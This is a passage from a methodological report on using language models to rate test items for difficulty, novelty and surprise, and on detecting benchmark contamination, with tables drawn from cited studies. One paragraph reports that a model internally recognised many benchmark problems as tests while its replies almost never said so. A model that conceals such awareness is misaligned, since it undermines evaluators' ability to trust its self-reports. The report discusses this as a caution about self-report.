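*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports more success with a fuller simulation. Open-weight models simulated classrooms of American pupils of varying ability in the 4th, 8th or 12th grade, and the researchers fitted IRT models to the simulated answers. They compared the estimated difficulties with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government test. Direct ratings were poor, but the simulations gave promising results under some conditions. Giving the simulated pupils names instead of numbers improved the predictions.

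### Wrong levels and wrong order

Wang and colleagues had models label reading and writing items easy, medium or hard, then checked both the levels and the order of the ratings. The table gives results for 217 items, using weighted kappa for the levels and Spearman correlation for the order.

| Model and setting | Correct labels | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, temperature 0 | 62% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
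| GPT-4.1, temperature 1 | 54% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 50% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 39% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 37% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With medium reasoning, GPT-5 labeled none of the 65 hard items as hard, rating 37 easy and 28 medium. GPT-5.4 labeled three of them hard. Yet GPT-5 ordered the items nearly as well as GPT-4.1 did at the default temperature of 1. (Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and 0 is the least random.) The two models therefore differed mostly in the levels they assigned, which matter less to an evaluator who groups items by rank.

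The same distinction matters in the results from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 items from 1 to 10, using up to eight prompts per model, and compared the ratings with official IRT difficulties converted to the same scale. With each model's best prompt, correlations ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model underestimated difficulty, by about three points for OpenAI's o3, 1.8 for GPT-4o and roughly one for most of the others.

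Llama ordered the items worst of the ten but had the lowest typical error, 1.40 points, because its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. Predicting the average difficulty for every item would have lowered the error to 1.19 points, but would not have shown which items were harder. Evaluators should therefore be suspicious of a rater whose only strength is a low average error.

*The "Easy Trap"* (La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, 2026) found that models ranked items by difficulty more accurately on a much smaller test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot rated each of 32 arithmetic items five times on a scale from 1 to 100. The study compared the ratings with the answers of 770 Indonesian undergraduates. Correlations with IRT difficulty ranged from 0.52 for Copilot to 0.70 for Claude.

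The worst misjudgements were on fractions. Only 34% of the students could work out 100 ÷ ½, and common wrong answers were 50 and 100. Only 38% chose the best estimate of 12/13 + 7/8, which is close to 2. Many chose 19, the sum of the numerators, or 21, the sum of the denominators. The models' difficulty ratings for both items ranged from 6 to 18 out of 100.

La Hadi and colleagues conclude that models overlook common misconceptions and judge an item's difficulty by when schools teach the topic. This fits the examples, since schools teach fractions early and many adults still get them wrong. But the test had only 11 fraction items, and the researchers did not ask the models which mistakes students would make. A model might predict those mistakes correctly and still not use them when it rates difficulty.

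### Why the results vary

Correlations from 0.1 to over 0.7 do not necessarily conflict, because the studies differ in ways that should change the result even for the same rater.

The subject being tested matters because some kinds of difficulty are visible in the text. In the primary-school study, correlations averaged 0.77 for subtraction, where larger numbers plainly make an item harder, and 0.50 for word problems. The word problems were in Dutch, which may also have lowered the figure. The USMLE's writers deliberately remove many surface clues to difficulty. In the ENEM study, the models received written descriptions in place of diagrams and tables, and their errors were significantly larger on those items for most combinations of model and prompt.

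The correlation between ratings and difficulty can depend as much on the range of difficulty in the set as on the rater. If a rater's correlation is 0.60 on a varied set, it falls to about 0.35 when the evaluator keeps only middle items whose difficulties are half as spread out, assuming the rater's errors stay the same size. Mixing several levels in one set raises the correlation. The Cambridge items run from B1, an intermediate level of English, to C2, the highest, and the average difficulty rises at each step. Part of a rater's correlation on these items can come from just recognizing the level of the passage.

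The arithmetic study has too few items to establish that Claude is a better rater than Copilot. With 32 items, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.73, and one of 0.70 has an interval from 0.46 to 0.84. The measure of difficulty also matters, since all four correlations rose by 0.08 to 0.15 when La Hadi and colleagues used the plain failure rate instead of IRT difficulty.

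The choice of prompt can change a rating considerably. When Brant and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same item with eight different prompts, its ratings typically had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 0.6 across four prompts. They also used prompts that asked for ratings for students in a named country, such as Finland or the Philippines. The average rating differed by only about a third of a point between countries, and the differences did not consistently match real differences in achievement. An evaluator should still name the population, but can't assume that the model will adjust its ratings to it.

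### Does knowing the answer hide the difficulty?

Li and colleagues attribute the poor ratings to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know something to forget what it was like not to know it. Several results fit this explanation. The lowest ratings often come from strong reasoning models, such as o3 on the ENEM. GPT-5 labelled items as easier when it reasoned for longer. *Take Out Your Calculators* found that the Gemma models, which were weaker at maths, predicted real difficulty better than the stronger Llama and Qwen models.

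Weak models are usually the worst raters, so knowledge does not generally get in the way. Across the 21 models that Li and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy on the items and the quality of its ratings is about 0.86. Among the nine models that solved at least 90% of the items, it drops to about 0.2. Being able to solve the items therefore seems to help a rater only up to a point. The strongest models can still rate well. Claude Opus 5, for example, was the best of the twelve raters on the medical examinations.

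The curse of knowledge explains ratings that are too low better than it explains ratings in the wrong order. A model that finds every item easy could still distinguish the harder ones. To order items by difficulty for students, it also needs information about what students get wrong, which solving the items doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues found that models have some of this information. On the Cambridge items, the wrong options that attracted models were partly the ones that attracted people (a correlation of 0.32). But the models' answers barely indicated which wrong options appeal especially to weaker students (0.09).

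Xiong and colleagues came close to testing the explanation directly. They showed pairs of items from the physician assistants' examination, along with their real difficulty, to Claude Opus 5 and had it write a guide for comparing new pairs. Claude wrote that many hard questions need little reasoning but depend on one specific fact, and that raters should not treat such questions as easy just because the fact seems elementary to a language model. With this guide, three of seven open-weight models chose the harder item more often than before and four less often. Gemma 4 31B, previously the best, fell from 63% to 58%. The guide contained other advice too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, but telling the models about the problem was not enough to solve it.

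Seeing the answer key could also make an item seem easier to a model, whether or not the model could solve it unaided. The primary-school study gave its models no answers and found high correlations, but they could have done most of the sums anyway. The cleanest test would be to have the same model rate the same items with and without the key, which takes little work for any items with known difficulty.

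### Which items separate strong students from weak ones

Difficulty alone does not show whether an item is good. Students may fail an item because it requires real understanding or because its wording is confusing. Test developers distinguish the two partly by the item's discrimination, which in its simplest form is the correlation between answering the item correctly and the student's total score. A confusing item tends to have low discrimination because strong students fail it almost as often as weak ones.

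Chen and colleagues asked 42 models to predict the discrimination of the 793 Cambridge items from their text and answers. Each model made predictions without a role and in three student roles, which gave 168 sets of predictions. The median correlation with the real values was −0.04. The highest, from GPT-5.5 in the weak-student role, was 0.15, or 0.17 when the researchers compared only items at the same level of English. Even these figures overstate how well the models predict, because they are the highest of 168. Using the average discrimination for an item's level as the prediction, without reading the item, gave a correlation of 0.27.

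The models' answers were more informative than their predictions. The researchers treated each combination of model and role as a student and calculated discrimination from the resulting table of right and wrong answers. Among items at the same level, these estimates correlated at 0.23 with the real values. Nearly all of the signal came from differences between models. When the researchers used only the four roles of a single model, the correlation averaged −0.01.

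A correlation of 0.23 is too low for accepting or rejecting items, but it can help decide which ones to review first. Reviewing the 20% of items with the lowest estimated discrimination would find 41% of those with poor discrimination (0.2 or less), about twice as many as reviewing the same number at random. Only about a quarter of the reviewed items would be poor. Difficulty ratings are not a reliable way to find poor items, because a rater can correctly predict that most students will fail an item without noticing that a flaw in the item is the reason.

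### Examples, training and recalibration

All three of the usual remedies require some items of known difficulty. The easiest is to include a few of these items in the prompt as examples. In the primary-school study, two examples raised the average correlation of printed absolute ratings from 0.49 to 0.58, but lowered that of pairwise comparisons from 0.73 to 0.71. On the reading and writing items, GPT-4.1's kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with three examples and to 0.47 with nine.

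Examples seem to help a model learn the range of values more than the order of the items. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 four items with known discrimination, its typical error fell and its overall correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.26. But among items at the same level of English, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The model had learned what values to expect at each level, but not how to distinguish items within a level.

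Showing a model hundreds of examples had a similar effect. Xiong and colleagues tested a USMLE rubric that Claude Opus 5 had written from all 466 training items and their difficulties. With the rubric, Claude Opus 5's weighted kappa on new items rose from 0.20 to 0.33, but it did not order the items any better. The other four commercial models ordered them worse with the rubric than without it.

Training a model on labelled items can also improve how it orders new items by difficulty, if there are enough labelled items and the new ones are similar. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a small language model, on 1,010 of their reading and writing items. On the 217 test items, it reached a kappa of 0.63 and a Spearman correlation of 0.63, slightly better than GPT-4.1's best results. A conventional classifier that used only features of the text reached 0.55 on both measures and identified hard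 items much better than the GPT-5 models did. But the training and test items came from the same examination and covered the same ten skills. On the medical items, the best entry in the 2024 competition had 466 training items but ordered new ones much less well than Claude Opus 5 later did without such training.

Recalibration corrects the level of the ratings after the model has made them. The simplest version adds a constant to every rating. This cut o3's typical error on the ENEM from 3.5 points to 1.8 but, as Brant and colleagues note, did not change the order of the items. About 50 items of known difficulty would be enough to estimate the constant to within half a point. Stretching or compressing the scale as well reduces the error further, but poor ordering limits the gain. If ratings have a correlation of 0.37 with measured difficulty, even the best straight-line correction would leave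 an error of about 1.1 points, only 7% less than the error from predicting the average difficulty for every item.

For the science benchmark, the evaluator could give 60 of the 300 questions to students and use the results both to recalibrate the ratings and to check their order. If the correlation between the ratings and the students' results were 0.45, its 95% interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.63. This would show that the ratings are better than chance, but not whether they are as good as an average teacher's. Using all 300 questions would narrow the interval to between 0.36 and 0.54, but the evaluator would then have student results for every question and no longer need the ratings.

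## Rating novelty and surprise, and comparing the ratings with perplexity

Evaluators can check a difficulty rating against records of who failed the item. For novelty and surprise, there are rarely records of how often people have seen an item before or what answer they expected. Evaluators can still rate both numerically in three ways.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What the number reflects |
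|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | Asks a model how novel or surprising the item is | The rater's judgement, on the scale in the prompt |
| Perplexity | Reads off the probability a model gives to each token of the item | How predictable the wording is for that model |
| Bayesian surprise | Asks a model whether a statement is true, before and after showing it the evidence | How far the model's stated belief moved |

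Verbal ratings and perplexity each take one call per item, but perplexity requires a model whose token probabilities the evaluator can read, usually an open-weight model. Bayesian surprise takes the most calls. With 30 answers before the evidence and 30 after, the 300 science questions would take 18,000 calls.

### The atypicality scale

ADeLe's atypicality scale is a detailed example of a verbal novelty rating. The rater judges how unlikely the task is to appear "in various sources (internet, textbooks, tests)" and how unlikely it is that anyone has met and memorised this particular item. The rater is supposed to ignore difficulty. The examples below are from the rubric, and some are shortened.

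| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact item appears in many places and its answer is well known | Name the capital of France |
| 1 | A very common task, and the item itself probably appears often | What is the derivative of sin(x)? |
| 2 | A fairly common task, but the item is probably known only in variations | What is 21251 + 28352? |
| 3 | A somewhat common task, but a rare item | Add a 16-digit number to a 17-digit one |
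| 4 | An infrequent item, or one worded very differently from usual | Work out which of five people are liars from what they say about each other |
| 5 or above | A task unlike those in print, or an item with no close relatives | Design 20 Formula 1 circuits shaped like constellations |

The scale combines the novelty of the task with the novelty of the particular item. Adding two numbers can be rated at level 0, 2 or 3, although the procedure is always the same. One example at level 4 is a simple question about the brain written in elaborate technical language, so unusual wording alone can raise the level. The combined rating suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could have memorised an item. An evaluator who wants to claim that a benchmark requires new kinds of reasoning would do better to ask for separate ratings of the task and the item.

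The rubric also reserves level 5 for tasks that do not appear in standard tests or benchmarks. An original puzzle would drop to level 4 if its author added it to a standard benchmark, even though its text stayed the same. A rater can't determine from the text alone whether this has happened.

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's atypicality ratings on 50 items. Agreement (r_WG) was 0.80 among the human raters and 0.83 between their consensus and GPT-4o, both slightly below the averages for the 18 scales. People and GPT-4o therefore have similar impressions of which items look uncommon. Checking whether the items really are uncommon requires a search of the web or of training data.

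Atypicality is also hard to separate from difficulty, since Zhou and colleagues describe its correlations with the other demands as high. The classifier that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability did less well on unfamiliar material, with an AUROC of 0.70 on new tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues interpret atypicality's contribution to its predictions as a sign of contamination, but models may fail unusual items because those items are harder. Removing all three measures from the full set of 19 lowered the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.83 on familiar tasks and from 0.75 to 0.73 on new benchmarks, so the other ratings contain most of the same information.

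### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so an expected token has a surprisal near 0 and an improbable one has a high surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the N tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

Here is the calculation for a text of three tokens, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

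| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| boils | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| quietly | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The surprisals add up to 6.91 and average 2.30, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last word had been "fast", which had a probability of 0.10, the perplexity would have been 4.6.

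### Familiar questions with surprising answers

The perplexity of a question depends on its wording, not on its answer. "Which takes longer on Venus, one rotation or one orbit of the Sun?" is an ordinary sentence about a common topic. Suppose a model gives 80% to one orbit and 20% to the correct answer, one rotation. The surprisal of the correct answer is then 1.61 nats, but it would be 0.22 if one orbit were correct. The question about otters carrying magnets up a lighthouse has improbable wording, but any competent model would give nearly all its probability to the correct answer, 21.

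An evaluator should therefore calculate the surprisal of the answer separately from the perplexity of the question, because a single perplexity for both would hide the difference. If the Venus question and its one-token answer totaled 40 tokens, increasing the answer's surprisal from 0.22 to 1.61 would raise the overall perplexity by only 3.5%.

To study whether a model does worse on surprising items, the evaluator needs to measure surprise with people or with another model. If the evaluated model gives the correct answer a probability of 20%, it will usually get the item wrong, so the items whose correct answers it gives low probability are largely the items it fails.

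### Perplexity and surprising research

The largest test of perplexity as a measure of surprise is *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, September 2025). Zhang and Evans used five models (OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and GPT-2) to calculate perplexity for the abstracts of more than 2 million scientific papers. They chose papers published soon after each model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised them.

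The models ranked the papers very similarly, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.93 for every pair of models. An evaluator who uses a small, free model will therefore probably get almost the same ranking as with a larger one. The ranking could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

To check perplexity against human judgement, Zhang and Evans looked at papers from year-end lists of breakthroughs in *Nature*, *Physics World* and *Chemical & Engineering News*. These papers had a higher average perplexity than others for every model tested. The same was true of papers that a panel of 11 scientists nominated as surprising, compared with ones they considered unsurprising.

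A difference between averages is of little use for judging single papers, though. The reported statistics imply that the breakthrough lists contained about 33 papers and that the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for the model with the weakest result. If the scores were normally distributed, this gap would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.67. The field may also matter, because physics and chemistry abstracts could be less predictable than average for reasons unrelated to breakthroughs.

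Perplexity had a much weaker relationship with reviewers' opinions. Among about 8,000 conference papers, average review scores rose with perplexity for every model, but the lowest correlation was only 0.03. In a sample this large, a correlation that small can be statistically significant and still be useless for judging individual papers. Perplexity was more informative about disagreement. Reviewers of high-perplexity papers used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often, and their confidence varied more. In the arts and humanities, some of the patterns reversed, and the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited.

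To address the objection that perplexity measures phrasing instead of ideas, Zhang and Evans replaced more and more words in the abstracts with synonyms. The perplexity settled less than half a standard deviation from its original value. They consider this change marginal, but half a standard deviation would move a paper from the middle of a normal distribution to the 69th percentile. The test also covers only one aspect of style, because synonyms leave the sentence structure, names and length mostly unchanged.

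### Rare words and novel metaphors

Research on metaphors helps show what perplexity measures, because people have rated the novelty of individual words in context. Crowd workers saw four examples at a time from a collection of 15,155 metaphorical words in English texts, and picked the most novel and the most conventional. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) compared the resulting scores with the surprisal of each word for models from the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

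The correlations were moderate. The smallest GPT-2 model had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.42, while Llama 3 8B reached 0.29. In a second method, the researchers first gave the model the whole sentence with a blank in place of the metaphor, then measured the metaphor's surprisal, so the words after the metaphor also affected the result. This raised the best correlation to 0.50.

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, suggest that word frequency explains why a small, old model predicts human judgements better than a larger one. They tested eight sizes of the Pythia model on the same metaphors and compared surprisal with how rare each word is in general English. Rarity correlated at 0.66 with the novelty ratings, against 0.45 for surprisal from the smallest Pythia model, which did best of the eight. Rarity did better even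 though it does not depend on the sentence. For example, "arrested" is equally rare in a police report and in "the arrested water", one of the metaphors in the collection.

Momen and Zarrieß also followed the smallest model through its training. Its surprisal matched the human novelty ratings best after only 128 training steps, with a correlation of 0.62. At that point, its surprisal correlated at 0.95 with word frequency in its training data, so the model had learned little more than which words are common. As it learned to use context, its surprisal correlated less with both word frequency and the novelty ratings.

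Word frequency seems to explain most of the relationship between surprisal and novelty in this collection. The published correlations imply that, among words of equal frequency, the smallest model's surprisal would correlate with novelty at only about 0.12. But surprisal also contains information that frequency doesn't. Momen and colleagues also tested sentences in which each of 104 words appeared once as a conventional metaphor and once as a novel one. Frequency can't distinguish the two uses, while surprisal did so with an AUROC of 0.64 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.75 for Qwen2.5 14B. The larger models did better on this test.

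An evaluator who uses perplexity to measure novelty should also calculate each item's average word frequency. If word frequency predicts people's novelty ratings as well as perplexity does, perplexity has no advantage as a measure of novelty.

### Length, names and style

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less context for predicting each token. The metaphor collection shows both this effect and the effect of style. The table gives the smallest GPT-2 model's perplexity on each kind of text (from Momen and colleagues) and the average length of the sentences containing the metaphors (from Momen and Zarrieß).

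| Kind of text | Perplexity | Average sentence length | Metaphors that people rated novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 134 | 17.5 | 1.4% |
| Fiction | 108 | 26.0 | 3.0% |
| News | 89 | 29.9 | 2.8% |
| Academic writing | 73 | 34.9 | 1.9% |

Conversation had the highest perplexity and the lowest share of novel metaphors. Perplexity also fell steadily as sentences got longer, but four kinds of text are too few to separate the effect of length from the effect of style.

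Adding up surprisal instead of averaging it causes the opposite problem. Suppose a 20-token question has an average surprisal of 3 and a 200-token question has an average of 2. The short question has the higher perplexity (20 against 7.4), but the long one has the higher total surprisal (400 against 60). Which question appeared more novel would therefore depend on whether the evaluator used a sum or an average. Zhang and Evans describe their measure as a sum over the words of an abstract, which would give long abstracts higher scores, but they report that the link with review times holds for abstracts of different lengths.

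A rare name can substantially raise the perplexity of a short item. Suppose a routine arithmetic question has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 25%, so its perplexity is 4. The evaluator then replaces "Anna" with "Featherstonehaugh", which takes up three tokens with a combined probability of one in a million. If nothing else changes, the perplexity rises to 6.2, although the arithmetic is the same.

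These effects make it risky to compare perplexity across a mixed benchmark. In a set with both short factual questions and long word problems, the differences in format will cause large differences in perplexity. Comparing items only with others of the same subject, format and approximate length partly solves this problem. Low perplexity is also ambiguous, since the wording may be ordinary or the model may have seen the item in training.

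### How Bayesian surprise works

Bayesian surprise measures how much a belief changes in response to evidence. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated research system that proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes and runs code to test it, and uses Bayesian surprise to decide where to look next.

They measure a model's belief by asking it many times whether the hypothesis is true and counting the answers. If the model answers "true" k times out of n, its belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. This curve shows how plausible each possible probability of the hypothesis is. They then show the model the experiment's results, ask n more times, and add the new answers to the old counts. The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the first, which measures how much the two differ.

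The table shows the calculation for three invented statements, with ten answers before the evidence and ten after.

| Statement | "True" before | "True" after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 25% | 59% | 3.16 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 75% | 86% | 0.58 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8% | 45% | 4.71 |

Agarwal and colleagues count a result as surprising only if the average belief reaches or crosses 50%. By this rule, A is surprising and B is not, which seems right. But C doesn't count either, although the model's answers reversed almost completely and C has the highest Bayesian surprise of the three. This happens because the second distribution still includes the answers from before the evidence, so if those were unanimous, the later answers must be unanimous in the opposite direction for the average to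 reach 50%. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the 50% rule to the later answers alone.

To use the method on a benchmark, the evaluator would turn each question and its correct answer into a statement. If the only evidence is the answer key, the model will probably accept nearly every statement after seeing it. The result would then depend almost entirely on the model's earlier answers, so the evaluator could use those directly and make half as many calls. Asking again is more useful when the evidence is an experiment, which may not convince the model.

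### Comparison with people's surprise

Agarwal and colleagues compared Bayesian surprise with asking the model directly. They ran the system on four datasets, using GPT-4o and a different measure to guide the search each time. In separate versions, they asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject then assessed each of 1,620 hypotheses.

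| Measure guiding the search | Average human surprise (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 |

The large difference suggests that asking a model whether something is surprising works badly, though several features of the experiment make the comparison less direct than it looks.

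The system found a separate set of hypotheses with each measure, so the 0.11 is the average surprise of the hypotheses it found when guided by the model's direct answers, not a correlation between a model's ratings and people's ratings of the same statements. The two measures also seem to have been based on different information. The direct question was about the hypothesis, while Bayesian surprise depended on the experiment's outcome. For example, a bold hypothesis may sound surprising even though the result that shows it to be false is unsurprising.

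The people did not rate surprise either. The form asked how strongly they believed each hypothesis, so the researchers must have inferred surprise by comparing those beliefs with the outcomes. Inferring surprise is arguably better than asking about it directly, because people who already know a result tend to think they expected it. But most of the surprising results came from plausible hypotheses that the data did not support, so people and GPT-4o may have agreed mainly because both tend to believe plausible statements.

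The average for Bayesian surprise was 0.67 overall, but between 0.62 and 0.66 among people with low, medium and high familiarity with the dataset. An ordinary average can't be higher than all of its parts, so the overall figure probably combines the three people's answers in a different way.

Surprise also depends on what a person has just learned. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) showed experts in neuroscience and social science 50 hypotheses per field from AutoDiscovery, along with the results of the five most similar earlier hypotheses. The experts changed their beliefs in about half of the cases. They agreed that the earlier results were informative for 13 of the 44 hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising in one field, and for 8 of the 32 in the other. The new results for these hypotheses may therefore not have been real surprises.

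The same problem can arise in a benchmark. If ten questions come from one unexpected experiment, someone who has seen nine of the answers will not find the tenth very surprising. A model that rates each question separately will miss this. The evaluator can either rate one question per source or state that the ratings assume no knowledge of the other answers.

### What a test on benchmark items would need

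None of these studies compared a model's ratings of how surprising the answers to benchmark items are with what people had expected. AutoDiscovery comes closest, but it used hypotheses about datasets. Evaluators who rely on verbal ratings of surprise should therefore test those ratings on their own items.

Questions that ask for the result of a recent experiment suit such a test well, because nobody knew the answer until the experiment was run. Before seeing the results, specialists would give a probability to each possible answer. If they gave the actual result 30% on average, its surprisal would be −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. A model would then be given the question and the result, and rate how surprising those specialists would find the result. The experiments should be newer than the model's training data, since otherwise the model may know how people reacted.

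The evaluator could also show the model a false version of each result, with the direction of the effect reversed. If specialists strongly expected a drug to lower blood pressure, a rise should get a high surprise rating and a fall should get a low one. A model that rates both versions as surprising is probably responding to the topic or the wording rather than to what specialists expect.

The ratings would need to do better than simpler measures, including word frequency, item length, question perplexity and a plain difficulty rating. The number of questions also matters. A correlation of 0.30 between the model's ratings and the specialists' surprisal would have a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.40 with 300 questions, but about 0.02 to 0.53 with 50, which is too wide to be of much use.

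Testing novelty ratings requires different evidence, because people's expectations about the answer don't show whether the item is new. Without seeing the model's ratings, specialists would have to search for the published item most similar to each benchmark item, note when it appeared, and judge how much of its solution carries over. Even a careful search can miss a similar item in a private collection or another language, so the result is an upper limit on the benchmark item's novelty.

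## Judging whether a model has seen an item before

Evaluators need evidence about the evaluated model's training data to report separate results for items that the model has and hasn't seen. A novelty rating can't provide that evidence. Few developers publish their training data, so most procedures rely on inferring exposure from the model's behavior.

| Procedure | Access needed | Main weakness |
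|---|---|---|
| Ask the model if it has seen the item | Ordinary prompts | The model has no record of its training data |
| Have it complete a hidden part | Ordinary prompts | Models can't reproduce most of what they were trained on |
| Have it guess a removed option or word | Ordinary prompts | A capable model can often work out the missing part |
| Min-K% Prob | Probabilities for the item's own tokens | Close to chance for text seen once |
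| Search the training text, with a language model checking for paraphrases | The training data | Rarely possible for commercial models |
| Compare scores on original and rewritten or newer items | Ordinary prompts, usually for several models | Gives a result for the benchmark, not for single items |

### Asking the model directly

The simplest procedure is to show the model an item and ask, "Have you seen this before?" The reply is weak evidence because training adjusts a model's parameters but leaves no list of documents for it to consult. The model may say "yes" only because the item looks like a typical benchmark question. It may say "no" because of how its developer trained it to talk about itself, even if it could complete the item word for word when given the first half.

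There seem to be no published direct tests of models' replies about whether they have seen an item, using items known to be in or out of their training data. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) comes close. Its trials paired a sentence from a model's training with a new one, and the model was correct if it had a lower loss (average surprisal) on the sentence from training. The researchers therefore measured recognition from probabilities, without asking the model anything.

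Research on other kinds of self-report gives reasons for caution about asking a model whether it has seen an item. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that most of models' trained self-description about consciousness disappeared when the researchers removed the formatting that marks a chat. Replies can also leave out information that the model has. According to Live in the Future's *Claude Suspected It Was Being Evaluated 26% of the Time*, Anthropic translated Claude's internal activations into English and found signs that the model took 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark for a test, though its replies almost never mentioned this. Recognising a test is different from having seen the item, but replies about exposure could be incomplete in the same way.

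An evaluator could run the missing test on a model with public training data, by asking the model whether it has seen each of 100 items from the data and 100 similar items that are not in it. Suppose the model answers "yes" for 60 of the seen items and 50 of the unseen ones. In a benchmark where half of the items were in the data, a "yes" would raise the probability that an item was seen only from 50% to 55%.

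### Completing a hidden part

A stronger test is to show the model part of an item and ask for the rest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a version that samples several continuations and measures how closely each one matches the hidden text. A match is convincing only if the hidden text is too long or unusual for a capable model to work out.

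OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more aggressive version of this test on a benchmark of 500 real software problems. GPT-5, which had the official solutions, spent up to 15 turns trying to get details of each task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or the problem text for some tasks, but OpenAI published only examples, not the share of tasks affected.

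The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained only the task's ID and the model returned the exact change to the code. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the prompt quoted part of the task description, and the model placed the new check before the username lookup, while the real fix places it after. OpenAI still calls the model's version the exact fix.

A model that knows the material an item was drawn from can appear to have seen the item itself. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models correctly named the faulty file up to 76% of the time from the problem description alone. They may have seen the benchmark, or known the software well enough to guess where the fault was.

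A similar test withholds the tools an item is supposed to require. BrowseComp, for example, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that the model scored 24.0% without web access or extended thinking. Some of the answers followed long deductions, so Anthropic also calculated a figure for short responses only, 15.1%, which it calls a better upper bound on memorisation. This is not a strict bound, since a model might recall some answers only after thinking for longer.

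A model's failure to complete an item is not evidence that it never saw the item. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that models don't memorise all of their training data, and that a given procedure can't extract everything they have memorised.

### The MMLU audit

Multiple-choice items allow a shorter test. The evaluator removes one wrong option, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it to write the missing one. In another version, the model fills in a word removed from the question.

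*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, March 2026) combined both versions with a web search and a rewording test. The audit covered six models and 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

The web search flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results and the correct answer also appeared there. It flagged 71 questions, or 13.8%. The rate was 18.1% in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM), 12.7% in professional subjects, 12.1% in the social sciences and 10.3% in the humanities. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, 66.7%, but that is six questions out of nine, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 88%.

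They also estimated that exposure had raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. They calculated these figures by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, and did not measure the effect by comparing how models did on flagged and unflagged questions.

The guessing test flagged a question if the model's version of the missing option shared at least half of its words with the original, or the model supplied the exact missing word. On average, it flagged 72.5% of the questions. For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote about 100 other MMLU questions in two ways, once with different wording and once with indirect descriptions in place of names.

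| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Accuracy, indirect | Flagged by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
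| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | 72.5% |

Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points with new wording and 7.0 points with indirect descriptions. However, the audit's results by subject imply a fall of 11.5 points for indirect descriptions, because they give a higher accuracy on the original questions (66.0%). Even a real fall may not be due to memorisation, since working out what an indirect description refers to adds a step to the question. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals, which memorisation of the original wording does not explain.

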